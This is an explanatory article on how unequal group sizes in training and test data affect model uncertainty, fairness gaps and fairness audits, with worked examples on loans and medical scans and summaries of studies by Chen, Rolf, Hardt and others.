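# Unequal group sizes in training and test data: effects on model uncertainty, fairness gaps and fairness audits

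## Groups, fairness gaps and two kinds of uncertainty

A machine-learning model learns to make predictions from examples, which often include far more people from some groups than from others. A hospital's archive may hold many more scans of men than of women, and a bank may have records of far more white borrowers than black ones. Algorithmic fairness researchers study this imbalance in group size because a model can be much less accurate for groups with few examples, and because the usual way of scoring models does little to reveal the difference in accuracy.

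Suppose that one group makes up 95% of a data set and another group 5%. A model classifies 96% of the larger group correctly and 76% of the smaller. Its overall accuracy is then

0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.76 = 0.95.

Among ten thousand people, that means 380 errors in the larger group of 9,500 and 120 in the smaller group of 500. The smaller group makes up 5% of the people but has nearly a quarter of the errors. Someone who sees only the overall accuracy of 95% cannot tell this model from one that is 95% accurate for both groups. Repairing the gap also brings little reward, since raising accuracy in the smaller group to 96% would raise overall accuracy by only one percentage point. A model could even be right only half the time on the smaller group and still score 95% overall, provided it got about 97.4% of the larger group right.

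Moritz Hardt made the same point in *How big data is unfair* (2014) with software that sorts user names into real and fake. An error rate of 5% might come from a model that gets half of all ethnic names wrong and all the rest right. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe in *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2022) that developers typically test only overall accuracy, and recommend reporting accuracy for each group. The fairness gap is the difference between groups on the chosen measure. In the example before Hardt's, it is 20 points of accuracy.

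### Groups and their error rates

A *training set* is the set of examples to which a developer fits a model. For a lender, these might be past applicants, each with *features*, such as income, debts and credit history, and a *label* recording whether the person repaid. A *test set* holds other examples, which the developer keeps out of the fitting and uses to count the model's mistakes. A *demographic group* is a set of people who share a characteristic such as gender, race or age, for instance all applicants over sixty. A model's predictions can still depend on that characteristic when the developer leaves it out of the features. *Classification*, a chapter of the same book by Barocas and colleagues, explains that many features, each slightly correlated with gender, can together predict it well.

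Accuracy lumps together two kinds of mistake that have very different consequences for an applicant. Call repayment the positive outcome. The *true positive rate* is the share of people who would repay whom the model approves: if it approves 90 out of 100 such people, the rate is 90%, and the other 10% is the *false negative rate*. The *false positive rate* is the share of people who would default whom the model approves anyway. (Some lenders predict default and call that the positive outcome, which swaps the meaning of the terms and causes a good deal of confusion.)

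Three common standards of fairness compare these rates across groups. *Demographic parity* requires the same approval rate in every group, regardless of who would repay. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed two alternatives in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. *Equal opportunity* requires the same true positive rate, so people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. *Equalized odds* requires both the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. If Ŷ is the decision, Y the true outcome and A the group, demographic parity means that Ŷ is independent of A, and equalized odds means that Ŷ is independent of A among people with the same Y.

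The standards can conflict. For example, suppose a larger group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 would repay, and a smaller group has 100, of whom 50 would repay. The table gives one rule for the larger group and two possible rules for the smaller.

| | Larger group | Smaller group, careful rule | Smaller group, random rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals among people who would repay | 720 of 800 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 38 of 50 (76%) |
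| Approvals among people who would default | 40 of 200 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 38 of 50 (76%) |
| Approval rate | 76% | 55% | 76% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 85% | 50% |

The careful rule satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity. The random rule satisfies demographic parity, although it picks 76 people from the smaller group without regard to whether they would repay. Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity for allowing this kind of selection, which they note can arise naturally when a lender has little or no training data on one group. They also object that demographic parity would forbid even a perfect predictor wherever repayment rates differ between groups.

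The careful rule also leaves a three-point gap in accuracy, even though both error rates are the same across the two groups, because fewer people in the smaller group repay. So saying that a model has "a fairness gap" means little without specifying the measure. A gap also doesn't prove that a group had too few examples. According to *Classification*, even the best possible predictor will generally have different error rates in groups whose rates of positive outcomes differ.

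### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from ignorance, and further information can reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself. In their example, a person might find it equally hard to say whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail and whether a coin will land heads or tails. A dictionary would settle the first question, but no information available before the toss would settle the second.

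Suppose a model diagnoses a tumour from scans, and the tumour looks somewhat different in women and men. The training set holds 9,500 scans of men and 500 of women, all of them sharp. With so few scans of women, many different rules fit them about equally well but give different diagnoses for the next woman. This uncertainty is epistemic, and another 5,000 scans of women would reduce it by eliminating most of the competing rules. Adding the same number of scans of men would help only to the extent that the tumour looks the same in both sexes.

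A hospital might have plenty of scans of both sexes but a scanner that blurs them. In some scans, the blur removes the detail that distinguishes a tumour from a harmless cyst, so even the best possible model would misclassify some of them. This unavoidable error is the *noise*, or Bayes error, and the uncertainty behind it is aleatoric. Ten times as many blurred scans would bring the hospital's model closer to the best possible model but could not lower its error below the Bayes error.

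Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only in a fixed setting, in particular with fixed features. A new scanner would reduce it by changing the features, since an added feature may separate two classes that overlapped. Adding features also tends to raise epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more features is harder to fit and needs more data. A hospital that replaces its scanner may therefore have too few scans to train the model well.

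Noise can also differ between groups. Barocas and colleagues recount that film and digital cameras have historically been better at photographing people with lighter skin, partly because manufacturers set the default colour balance for lighter skin and partly because a camera captures only a limited range of brightness. A collection of photographs with equal numbers of light-skinned and dark-skinned people could therefore still hold less usable information about the dark-skinned people.

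More data does not remove every kind of epistemic uncertainty. If a developer allows only straight-line rules and the true pattern is curved, even unlimited data will yield only the best straight line. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call doubt about the right type of rule *model uncertainty*, and doubt about which rule of the chosen type is best *approximation uncertainty*. In very flexible models such as neural networks, model uncertainty almost vanishes, but approximation uncertainty tends to be high, especially where data are sparse. A neural network trained on many men and few women therefore tends to have high approximation uncertainty for women.

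A single predicted probability does not show which kind of uncertainty it reflects. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of one half, and so does someone who has no idea how the coin is weighted. Similarly, a model's "50% chance of a tumour" for a woman may be due to an ambiguous scan or a shortage of women in the training data. Separating the two requires an additional method, such as training several models and measuring how much their predictions differ.

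### Number, share, test cases and labels

People who call a group "underrepresented" in a data set may have any of four conditions in mind, and the remedies differ.

Whether a group has few training examples depends on their absolute number, not on the group's share of the data. A hospital with 500 scans of men and 500 of women has few scans of women, even though they make up half of its data, and its model's predictions will be uncertain for both sexes.

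A group may instead have a small share of the training set. An archive of a million scans, 50,000 of them of women, has the same 5% share as the opening example, but it has a hundred times as many women. If the women still fare badly, weight is a likely reason. Standard training looks for the model with the lowest average loss, a numerical penalty for errors, over all examples. That average splits by group just as accuracy does:

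average loss = 0.95 × loss on men + 0.05 × loss on women.

If no available rule suits both sexes, the rule with the lowest average error will suit men better. A developer can correct this by giving each scan of a woman nineteen times the weight of a scan of a man, so that the two groups count equally.

The same correction helps much less at the hospital with 9,500 men and 500 women. Counting each woman's scan nineteen times gives women the same total weight as men, but the model still has only 500 women to learn from. A model can do worse on a group because the group has few examples or because it has little weight, and reweighting addresses only the weight. The two problems usually occur together, which is probably why people often treat them as one.

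Too few test examples limit what an auditor can find out, though they do not make any prediction worse. If a test set contains 50 women and only five of them have a tumour, each missed tumour lowers the measured true positive rate for women by 20 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues set this problem aside when they define their standards. For cases where groups and outcomes are "reasonably well balanced", they assume that samples give very accurate estimates of the relevant rates, but this assumption fails for small groups.

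Finally, *class imbalance* means that some labels are much rarer than others. A classifier that predicts for each person that they will not die in traffic next year is highly accurate but, as *Classification* notes, worthless for assessing the risk. The same can happen within a group. Suppose an archive holds 20,000 scans of women and as many of men, and 40 of the women have a tumour. A model that classifies every woman as healthy is right about women 99.8% of the time but has a true positive rate of zero. Balancing the numbers of men and women would not help, because they are already equal and the archive has too few scans of women with tumours.

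### Representative and balanced data

Two lines of argument brought group sizes into the debate about fairness in 2014. Solon Barocas, who works on the ethics of data mining, and the lawyer Andrew Selbst posted the law-review article *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that August (final version 2016). *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) explained part of its reasoning to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law. An employer's records may contain few members of a protected group because the employer used to reject them, because recruiters looked elsewhere, or because members of the group had less access to the technology that generates the records. If the few older employees who excel at a job have different credentials from the many younger ones who do, a model is unlikely to give the older employees' qualities as much weight.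 This account attributes the problem to the sample, which does not match the pool of qualified people.

Hardt's essay *How big data is unfair* followed in September. Under the heading "sample size disparity", Hardt argues that models of minorities will tend to be worse even when the data are free of bias, because classifiers generally improve with more data and a minority by definition supplies proportionately less of it. Barocas and colleagues later combined this argument with the earlier one about faulty samples. A uniform random sample already contains fewer members of a minority, and data from settings such as the technology industry or social media may contain fewer still.

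The two arguments rest on different ideals. A *representative* data set, in the sense used here, has the same group shares as the population, so if 5% of patients are women, 5% of the scans are of women. A *balanced* data set has equal shares. Outside this field, "representative" is used much more loosely. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) starts from a 1979 survey in which the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller found six uses of "representative sample", one of them an unsupported assertion. The two uses that matter most for fairness are a miniature of the population, with every group in proportion, and coverage, which requires only that the sample include at least one member of every relevant group.

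Balance is a stricter requirement than coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe one measure of diversity, the entropy of the group shares, −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ, where sᵢ is the share of group i. With logarithms to base 2, two equal groups score 1, the maximum, and a split of 95 to 5 scores about 0.29. Because the measure depends only on shares, a data set of just five men and five women also scores 1.

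Whether representative or balanced data is better depends on the purpose. To estimate how often a model will err across all its users, a developer wants a representative test set, or weights that restore each group's share of the population. Survey designers have long combined the two approaches. A US health survey that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite interviewed extra black people, Hispanic people and young adults, then weighted the answers to match the population. Balance becomes harder as the number of characteristics grows. Researchers who tried to balance the people shown in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, could do so for only one characteristic at a time, because combinations such as race and gender left too few pictures in some groups.

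For a long time, researchers mostly assumed rather than measured how much a group gains from a larger presence in the data. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) still describes the relationship as not fully explored, although studies of genetic data had found vast differences in performance between well-represented and underrepresented groups. Hardt was pessimistic about a technical fix because anyone who could get a better model from less data would use the method on the general population too, "for a corresponding gain". This argument seems too hasty, because a method that saves data will help the larger group little if that group already has more examples than the task requires, and it may help the smaller group a lot.

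Hardt's other qualification has held up better. If two groups are alike in every way relevant to the prediction, extra examples of either group help both, and the smaller group need not be worse off. *Classification* adds that people who distinguish two groups presumably suspect that they differ in some relevant way. How well scans of men can substitute for scans of women may vary by disease.

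## How few training examples raise a group's error rate

Suppose a hundred hospitals each train a model on scans of 500 women drawn at random from the same population. A new patient's scan shows an uncommon pattern. Nine out of ten women with this pattern have a tumour, so the best prediction is "tumour". But some hospitals have seen the pattern only once or twice, or only in healthy women, and 30 of the hundred models predict that the patient is healthy. If each hospital had scans of 9,500 women, perhaps only two models would make that prediction.

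The chance that a randomly chosen model misdiagnoses a patient with this pattern is

0.70 × 0.1 + 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.34,

because the models that predict a tumour are wrong one time in ten and the others nine times in ten. With the larger samples, the chance is 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116. The scan holds the same information in both cases, so the extra 22 percentage points of error come entirely from disagreement among the models.

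### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, apply this reasoning to fairness gaps. For each person they define an *optimal* prediction, the best one that the available features allow, and a *main* prediction, the one that most models would make if a developer trained them on many samples of the same size. Noise is how often the optimal prediction is wrong. Bias is the error from any difference between the main prediction and the optimal one. Variance is how often an individual model departs from the main prediction. Averaged over a group's members, these terms add up to the group's error:

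error = noise + bias + variance.

For the patient above, the noise is 10%, the bias is zero, and the variance is 30% with small samples and 2% with large ones. These add up to 40% and 12%, more than the true error rates of 34% and 11.6%, because a model that departs from the optimal prediction is sometimes right by luck. Chen and colleagues correct for this by giving the noise term less weight where models often depart from the optimal prediction. They also count variance as negative where the main prediction is wrong, because a model that departs from a wrong main prediction does better than one that follows it. When error is measured as squared distance, as in predicting a salary, the terms add up to the true error without correction.

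"Bias" here means a kind of error, not prejudice. It arises when a developer allows only rules that are too simple for the true pattern, and it can differ between groups. For example, a straight line may fit a curved relationship well in the range where most men fall but badly where most women do.

Subtracting one group's error from the other's gives the fairness gap:

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|,

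where N, B and V are the noise, bias and variance of groups 0 and 1. The differences can cancel. If men have 5% more noise and women 5% more variance, the gap is zero, even though more scans of women would make the model better for them. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that the smaller group had enough examples.

The decomposition is useful because each term has its own remedy. More examples reduce variance. A more flexible model reduces bias, but it usually adds variance and so needs more examples. Only new features reduce noise. Chen and colleagues point out that a group whose features vary more widely may have higher variance than another group, even when both have the same number of examples.

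Their Proposition 1 shows that if noise differs between two groups, a model can have an expected gap of zero only if it uses additional information or has more bias or variance than the optimal predictor. The optimal predictor has no bias or variance, so its gap equals the difference in noise. Without additional information, only a difference in bias or variance could offset that. Suppose the noise is 4% for men and 10% for women. However many scans a hospital collected, its optimal predictor would still have a gap of six percentage points. The hospital could close the gap by making the model wrong about another 6% of men, which would not help women, or it could look for a measurement that supplies the information missing from women's scans.

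The proposition is little more than arithmetic, but using it requires knowing the noise, which is hard to estimate. A developer can estimate variance by retraining the model on random subsets of the data and counting how often its predictions change. Separating noise from bias is much harder. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no method of estimating noise is guaranteed to converge on the right answer without further assumptions about the data.

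### Learning curves for each group

A developer who can't measure the three terms directly can still watch how a group's error changes as the training set grows. The group's *learning curve* plots its error against the number of its training examples, n. Chen and colleagues assume that the curve eventually takes the form

error = a·n^(−b) + d.

The first part shrinks as the number of training examples grows; *a* sets its size and *b* sets how fast it shrinks. The second part, *d*, is the error that would remain even with unlimited data, which consists of the noise and any remaining bias. Chen and colleagues note that curves of this shape fit methods as different as neural networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar training examples.

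If both sexes have the same curve in the example of the hospital with scans of 9,500 men and 500 women, with a = 2, b = 0.5 and d = 0.04, the error is 6.1% for men and 12.9% for women. The whole gap of almost seven points comes from group size, since the task is equally hard for both sexes. Another 500 scans of women would cut their error to 10.3%, while another 500 scans of men would cut theirs by only 0.05 points. If the archive grew tenfold with the same proportions of men and women, the gap would shrink to 2.2 points.

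Learning theory gives a rough idea of b. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies guarantees on each group's error separately. If the available rules include a perfect one for each group, even if it differs between groups, the guaranteed error falls roughly as 1/n (b = 1). Without perfect rules, the usual guarantee covers only the error beyond that of the best available rule, and it falls as 1/√n (b = 0.5). A group with 99 times fewer examples than another has a guarantee about 99 times weaker in the first case and about ten times weaker in the second. Both are worst-case guarantees, and a model may do much better on real data.

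More data doesn't always narrow a gap. In the hospital example, suppose that the floor is 6% for men and still 4% for women. Women start with the higher error rate because the training data includes so few of them, but with a hundred times as much data their error rate would be 4.9% and the men's 6.2%. The gap would have closed at some point and reopened in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues show that two such curves can cross up to twice, so the direction of the gap at one training size is a poor guide to its direction at another.

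### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas on three data sets. The simple account, that the smaller group does worse because it has too few examples, needs qualification in all three.

The first dataset holds census records of 32,561 Americans, 67% of them men, and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Chen and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and left gender out of the features. Men, the larger group, had the higher total error, by 8.5 percentage points (give or take 6.9). The likely reason is noise, which one estimate put between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women. About 30% of the men but only about 10% of the women earned more than $50,000, so guessing "low income" for everyone would be wrong about three times as often for men.

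The order reverses for false negatives. The model missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. This rate depends on how many high earners of each sex the model can learn from, and the data set has only about 1,100 high-earning women, compared with about 6,500 high-earning men. A random sample of 1,000 people would include about 33 high-earning women, and a sample of 10,000 about 330. When Chen and colleagues enlarged the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap in false negative rates fell by 40%. Developers sometimes accept lower accuracy to narrow the gap, but this result is a good reason to try collecting more data first.

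The fitted curves also predict that, with unlimited data from the same population, the gap in false negative rates would shrink from the six points between the two rates above to about four. The gap in false positive rates, which are higher for men, would stay at about eight points. The evidence for the false negative prediction is weak, because the false negative rate for women is uncertain by 6.4 points either way.

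Chen and colleagues looked for occupations with unusually large gaps to find out what else might be going wrong. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men. They suspect that the features explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, dividing managerial jobs into finer categories might help more than adding people to the data.

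The second study used doctors' and nurses' notes on 25,879 intensive-care patients in Boston to predict which of them would die in hospital. White patients made up about 71% of the data, but Hispanic patients, at just over 3%, had the lowest error rate. Patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other", about 15% of the data, had the highest. Death rates explain part of this pattern, because rarer outcomes tend to produce fewer errors, and 10.3% of Hispanic patients died compared with 18.4% of the "other" group. But the model's error rates for black and Hispanic patients were very different even though black patients died at nearly the same rate, 10.9%, so death rates can't explain all of it.

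Some of the gaps between ethnic groups narrowed as the training set grew. But among patients whose notes mainly concerned cancer, the error ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for the "other" group, and the learning curves suggested that more notes would help little. Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories instead. This large gap seems to come mostly from information missing from the notes, even though several groups in the data were small.

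On the surface, the third study comes closest to showing the effect of group size alone. Chen and colleagues predicted star ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews, of which 82% were for books by men and 18% for books by women. The mean squared error was 0.224 for men's books and 0.358 for women's. When the training set grew but the shares stayed the same, both errors fell and the difference persisted. The fitted floors were practically equal, at 0.0011 for men's books and 0.0013 for women's. They concluded that sampling more reviews of women's books might eliminate the gap.

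These floors are hard to believe. A mean squared error of 0.0011 would mean that a model with enough data could typically infer a rating to within about 0.03 stars from the words alone, although two readers who write similar reviews often give different ratings. Chen and colleagues themselves show that estimated floors can be unreliable. They trained models on between 32 and 131,072 examples from an artificial data set whose true noise they knew, and curves fitted to the smaller training sets could not estimate the floors accurately.

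They also ran a more direct test, holding the number of training reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raising the number for women's books from a tenth of that to the same 1,939. The error for women's books fell far below both the error for men's books and its own level in the full data set. Extra reviews of women's books can't explain the improvement over the full data set, which already held about 1,900 of them. The full set differed mainly in having more than four times as many reviews of men's books, so a likelier explanation is that reviews of women's books had more weight in training in the direct test. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the direct test used linear regression and the full-data result came from a random forest. Still, the experiment supports changing each group's share of the training data at least as much as it supports collecting more data.

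### What a group gains from other groups' data

A learning curve that counts only a group's own examples ignores everything that the model learns from other people. In preliminary tests, Chen and colleagues found that training a separate model for each group raised the error for both, because neither model could learn from the other group. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, therefore extend the curve with a second term:

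risk = σ²·n_g^(−p) + τ²·n^(−q) + δ.

Risk is the group's expected loss, n_g is the number of training examples from the group, n is the total number from all groups, and δ is the floor. The size of σ² relative to τ² shows how much the group depends on its own examples. If each group has its own model, τ is zero. *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market* (2025) makes this assumption for simplicity, but notes that it remains unclear how a learning curve should depend on both the number of examples and the demographics of the people in them. If group membership makes no difference to the prediction and the model reflects this, σ is zero, and a group with 100 training examples does as well as one with 9,900.

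Rolf and colleagues work out a case between these extremes. Suppose that pay depends on k features, such as experience and education, and that each feature has the same effect in two groups, but the groups differ in starting pay. The model must learn one shared slope for each feature and a separate *intercept*, or baseline, for each group. Let the noise have a variance of 1.

If the model already had the right slopes, it could subtract the effects of experience, education and so on from each person's pay. What is left is the group's baseline plus that person's noise. The natural estimate of the baseline is the average of these remainders over the n_g people in the group, and the average of n_g independent values, each with variance 1, has variance 1/n_g. Any error in the baseline carries over to every prediction for that group. For groups of 9,900 and 100, this adds

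1/9,900 ≈ 0.0001 and 1/100 = 0.01

to the expected squared error. The slopes add about k/n, where n is all 10,000 people, and this part is the same for both groups. With ten features it is about 0.001. The total is then 1.0011 for the larger group and 1.011 for the smaller.

A group 99 times smaller thus has 99 times the error from estimating its baseline, but its total error is only about 1% higher because almost all of the total is noise. A separate model for the smaller group would have to learn all ten slopes from 100 people, which would raise the group's added error from 0.011 to about 0.12. If 20 coefficients differed between the groups instead of one, the smaller group's added error would be at least 20/100, or 0.2. The number of examples a group needs depends on how much the model has to learn about that group in particular.

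As with the women's scans, giving the 100 people extra weight would not help, because counting each of them 99 times would leave the average of their remainders the same.

In *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) calculate how precisely a model of a given size can estimate an individual patient's risk. Their formula sets the variance of the model's coefficients equal to 1/n times the inverse of the *unit information*, where n is the number of participants and the unit information is roughly what an average participant adds to knowledge of the coefficients. When few participants are Asian, the average participant provides little information about a coefficient that applies only to Asian patients.

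Riley and colleagues applied the formula to a model of acute kidney injury. When the model left out ethnicity and had data on 511 participants, the 95% uncertainty interval around a patient's estimated risk was on average 0.17 wide for both white and Asian patients. When it included ethnicity and had data on 795 participants, the average width was 0.13 for white patients, 0.24 for black patients, 0.29 for Hispanic patients and 0.35 for Asian patients. The interval for Asian patients became about twice as wide even though the number of participants grew by more than half. An interval of 0.35 might run from a 10% risk to a 45% risk, which is of little use to a doctor. Rolf and colleagues similarly found in experiments that including group membership as a feature could increase the loss for very small groups.

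Leaving ethnicity out of a model is not always better, because the intervals measure variance, not bias. If Asian patients really have a different risk from white patients with the same test results, a model without ethnicity will give Asian patients precise but wrong estimates, and the narrow intervals will hide the error.

When a model has no group-specific part, the error that variance adds for a group can be unrelated to the group's size. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) studies a single linear rule that must serve two groups, assuming at first that the developer already knows how the features vary and move together in each group. Sampling error shifts the rule away from its target, and the same shifted rule applies to everyone. If the features vary in the same way in both groups, the expected added error is equal for both, whether the training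 set holds 5,000 people from each or 9,900 from one and 100 from the other. If the features vary more in one group, the expected added error is greater for that group, which may well be the larger one.

This result holds only under narrow conditions. It concerns averages over many possible training sets, and in a single training set, sampling error can help one group and hurt the other. If the developer must also estimate how the features vary, this adds error that grows with the difference between the groups' ideal rules and can affect the groups unequally. The added error is also measured against the best shared rule for the chosen weights, which may already fit one group much better than the other. Even so, the result corrects a common assumption. A shortage of examples raises a small group's variance above a larger group's when there is something the model can learn only from the small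 group's examples. Large neural networks probably meet this condition often, since they are flexible enough to learn separate patterns for women and men without being told each person's gender.

### Fitting the curves to real data

Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to five data sets and found that the benefit a group got from other groups' data varied widely. For photographs of animals and vehicles, a group's error depended almost entirely on the number of its own examples. The fitted exponents p were 0.47 and 0.54, so quadrupling a group's images roughly halved the part of its error that more images could remove. In the skin-lesion data, adding images of younger people barely reduced the error for people aged 55 and over, but the error for younger people did fall as the total number of images grew. For book reviews, students' records from online courses, and census data on income,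 the total number of examples had more influence than the number from the group itself.

The fits describe the observed errors reasonably well, but the individual estimates are much less reliable. For reviews of fantasy books, p was 0.02, so a thousandfold increase in such reviews would reduce the first term by only 13%. Over the sizes that a researcher can actually test, a term that falls so slowly looks almost exactly like a floor. The fitted floor was practically zero, with a standard deviation of 0.72, and the data cannot show whether the error would eventually vanish. For history books, the fitted floor was 0.41 stars of average error, more than ten times what the floors of Chen and colleagues would allow for a similar task, although the two studies used different samples and models. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading much into their estimates and cite the 2018 study as an example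 of such a reading.

The instability can affect decisions about how to compose a training set. Rolf and colleagues drew pilot samples of 5,000 reviews, half from each genre, and used the fitted curves to recommend each genre's share of a new training set of 40,000 reviews. Over ten repetitions, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

The formula also assumes that extra examples never hurt, whichever group they come from. Rolf and colleagues found an exception in a collection of skin images from several studies. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all of its images showed harmless lesions. On images from the other studies, removing it raised the chance that the model ranked a random malignant lesion above a random harmless one from 89% to 90.5%. Extra examples can also raise the error temporarily when they all come from a single population.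 *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, documents many irregular curves, including some where the error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again. For one classical linear method, the error peaks when the number of examples equals the number of features. A separate model trained for a small group could be at such a peak while the larger group's model was well past it.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tried to fit the formula of Rolf and colleagues to chest X-ray data but abandoned it. For one of the two sexes, the estimate of σ was 278 with a standard deviation of 647. They attribute the problem to groups whose error hardly changes with their share of the data, which makes the power law's parameters hard to estimate. They then trained a model on a mixed sample and trained it further on eleven data sets of equal size, in which a group's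 share ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Instead of fitting the formula, they measured a slope, defined as the change in the group's performance over the whole range.

For chest X-rays, the slopes for sex and race were close to zero. For skin lesions, the slope was almost six points of balanced accuracy (the average of a model's accuracy on positive and on negative cases) for sex, and about 13 points for the clinic or collection that an image came from. On average, the slopes of the loss were about twice as steep when a group's share was below 10% or above 90%, as expected if the first few hundred examples help the most.

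Before the further training began, the chest X-ray model had already learned from about 33,000 images, roughly half of them of women. It may therefore have been on the flat part of its learning curve, so a flat slope in this experiment doesn't mean that a model can do without images of women. The skin model had started with only 2,000 images and was probably still on the steep part. Differences in starting data can't fully explain the slopes, though. Alloula and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how rare a group was in the first round of training and how much it gained from a larger share in the second. Patients with tubes or other support devices appeared in less than a quarter of the original X-rays, but their slope was only about one point. The results for detecting toxic online comments looked much more like a learning curve, with a slope of about two points for comments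 that mention gender (a fifth of the data) and about nine points for comments that mention sexual orientation (only 3%).

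## How a shared model comes to fit the larger group

More data reduces variance, but it does not give a small group more weight in the average loss if the group shares stay the same.

### One threshold for two groups

Suppose a clinic refers patients to a specialist when a test score exceeds some threshold. The best threshold is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, perhaps because healthy people in group B tend to have higher scores. Each group's loss is the squared distance between the clinic's threshold and the group's own best threshold. If group B makes up 5% of patients, the average loss at threshold t is

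0.95·t² + 0.05·(t − 1)².

This is smallest where its slope, 1.9·t + 0.1·(t − 1), is zero, which gives t = 0.05. The table compares this threshold with two alternatives.

| | Threshold | Loss for A | Loss for B | Average over patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 |
| Equal weight for each group | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A threshold for each group | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

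Under standard training, the threshold equals group B's share of the data, regardless of how many patient records the clinic has. If α is group A's share, the gap in loss is α² − (1 − α)² = 2(α − ½), so it grows in proportion to how far A's share exceeds one half.

Equal weighting closes the gap by raising group A's loss. Because A has nineteen times as many members, the average loss over all patients rises more than fivefold. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) contains a short proof that when a model has the lowest average loss of those available, switching to another that is better for one group must hurt some other group. If the other model did at least as well for every group and better for one, its average loss would be lower still, which is a contradiction. A developer who starts from the model with the lowest average loss can therefore avoid this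 trade-off only by widening the choice of models. In practice, training on limited data rarely finds that exact model, so there may be room to help one group without hurting another.

The effect of group size also depends on the loss. With the plain distance instead of the squared distance, the fitted threshold would be exactly 0 whenever group B's share was below one half, so group B would have no influence on it.

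### Letting the model use group membership

The conflict disappears if the clinic may use a different threshold for each group. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017) describes the simplest way to do this, which is to split the data by group and train a separate classifier on each part. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) notes that separate classifiers can be at least as accurate for each group as a pooled one. This is true of the best available rules, but a developer has to estimate those rules, and must now estimate group B's threshold from group B's patients alone.

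Suppose each patient's record gives a noisy estimate of their group's best threshold, with a variance of 9. With 10,000 patients, 500 of them from group B, a separate threshold for B has an expected loss of 9/500 = 0.018, compared with about 0.9 under a shared threshold. With 100 patients, five of them from B, the separate threshold has an expected loss of 9/5 = 1.8, while the shared threshold has a lower loss of 0.9025 + 9/100 ≈ 0.99. An equally weighted shared threshold lowers the loss further, to about 0.72, because the data from A reduce its variance. At a 5% share, group B needs about ten patients before a separate threshold beats the standard shared one.

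*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) points out that adding group membership to the features of a sufficiently rich model is equivalent to training separate classifiers, with the advantage that the model can still learn from all groups' data where their best rules agree. The model must be sufficiently rich because a linear model with a group indicator can shift the threshold for group B, but it cannot learn that a symptom matters more in B than in A unless the developer adds a term for that difference.

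Even a model that could fit both groups perfectly may fit the larger one first. Neural networks learn by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts each parameter in proportion to how steeply the average loss changes with it. Suppose the clinic's model has a separate threshold for each group, both starting at 0.5, and each adjustment is 0.1 times the slope. Each step closes 19% of the remaining distance to the target for group A but only 1% for group B, whose losses have a weight of 5% in the average. After 20 steps, A's threshold has covered more than 98% of its initial distance and B's only 18%. B's threshold needs about 420 steps to cover the same share as A's.

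In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) develop a general theory of this problem. They show that standard training can produce a "stereotypical" predictor, which captures the majority's traits and neglects features specific to the minority, and they derive a lower bound on the extra training needed to get past it. In such cases, training longer or giving the smaller group more weight may narrow the gap without new data.

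### From group size to missed positives

A shift in group shares can also change who gets a loan. Suppose a lender ignores group membership and sorts applicants into three credit patterns, with a third of each group in each pattern. It approves all applicants with a given pattern if at least half of them would repay.

| Credit pattern | Repay in A | Repay in B | Repay overall, B at 5% | Repay overall, B at 50% |
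|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 50% | 88% | 70% |
| Middling | 40% | 70% | 41.5% | 55% |
| Weak | 10% | 20% | 10.5% | 15% |

In both groups, 140 out of 300 applicants would repay. When group B makes up 5% of the data, the lender approves only strong applicants, so the true positive rate is 64% for group A (90 of 140) and 36% for group B (50 of 140). When each group makes up half of the data, the lender also approves middling applicants, and the rates rise to 93% for A and 86% for B. The gap shrinks from 29 points to 7, although no applicant's chance of repaying has changed.

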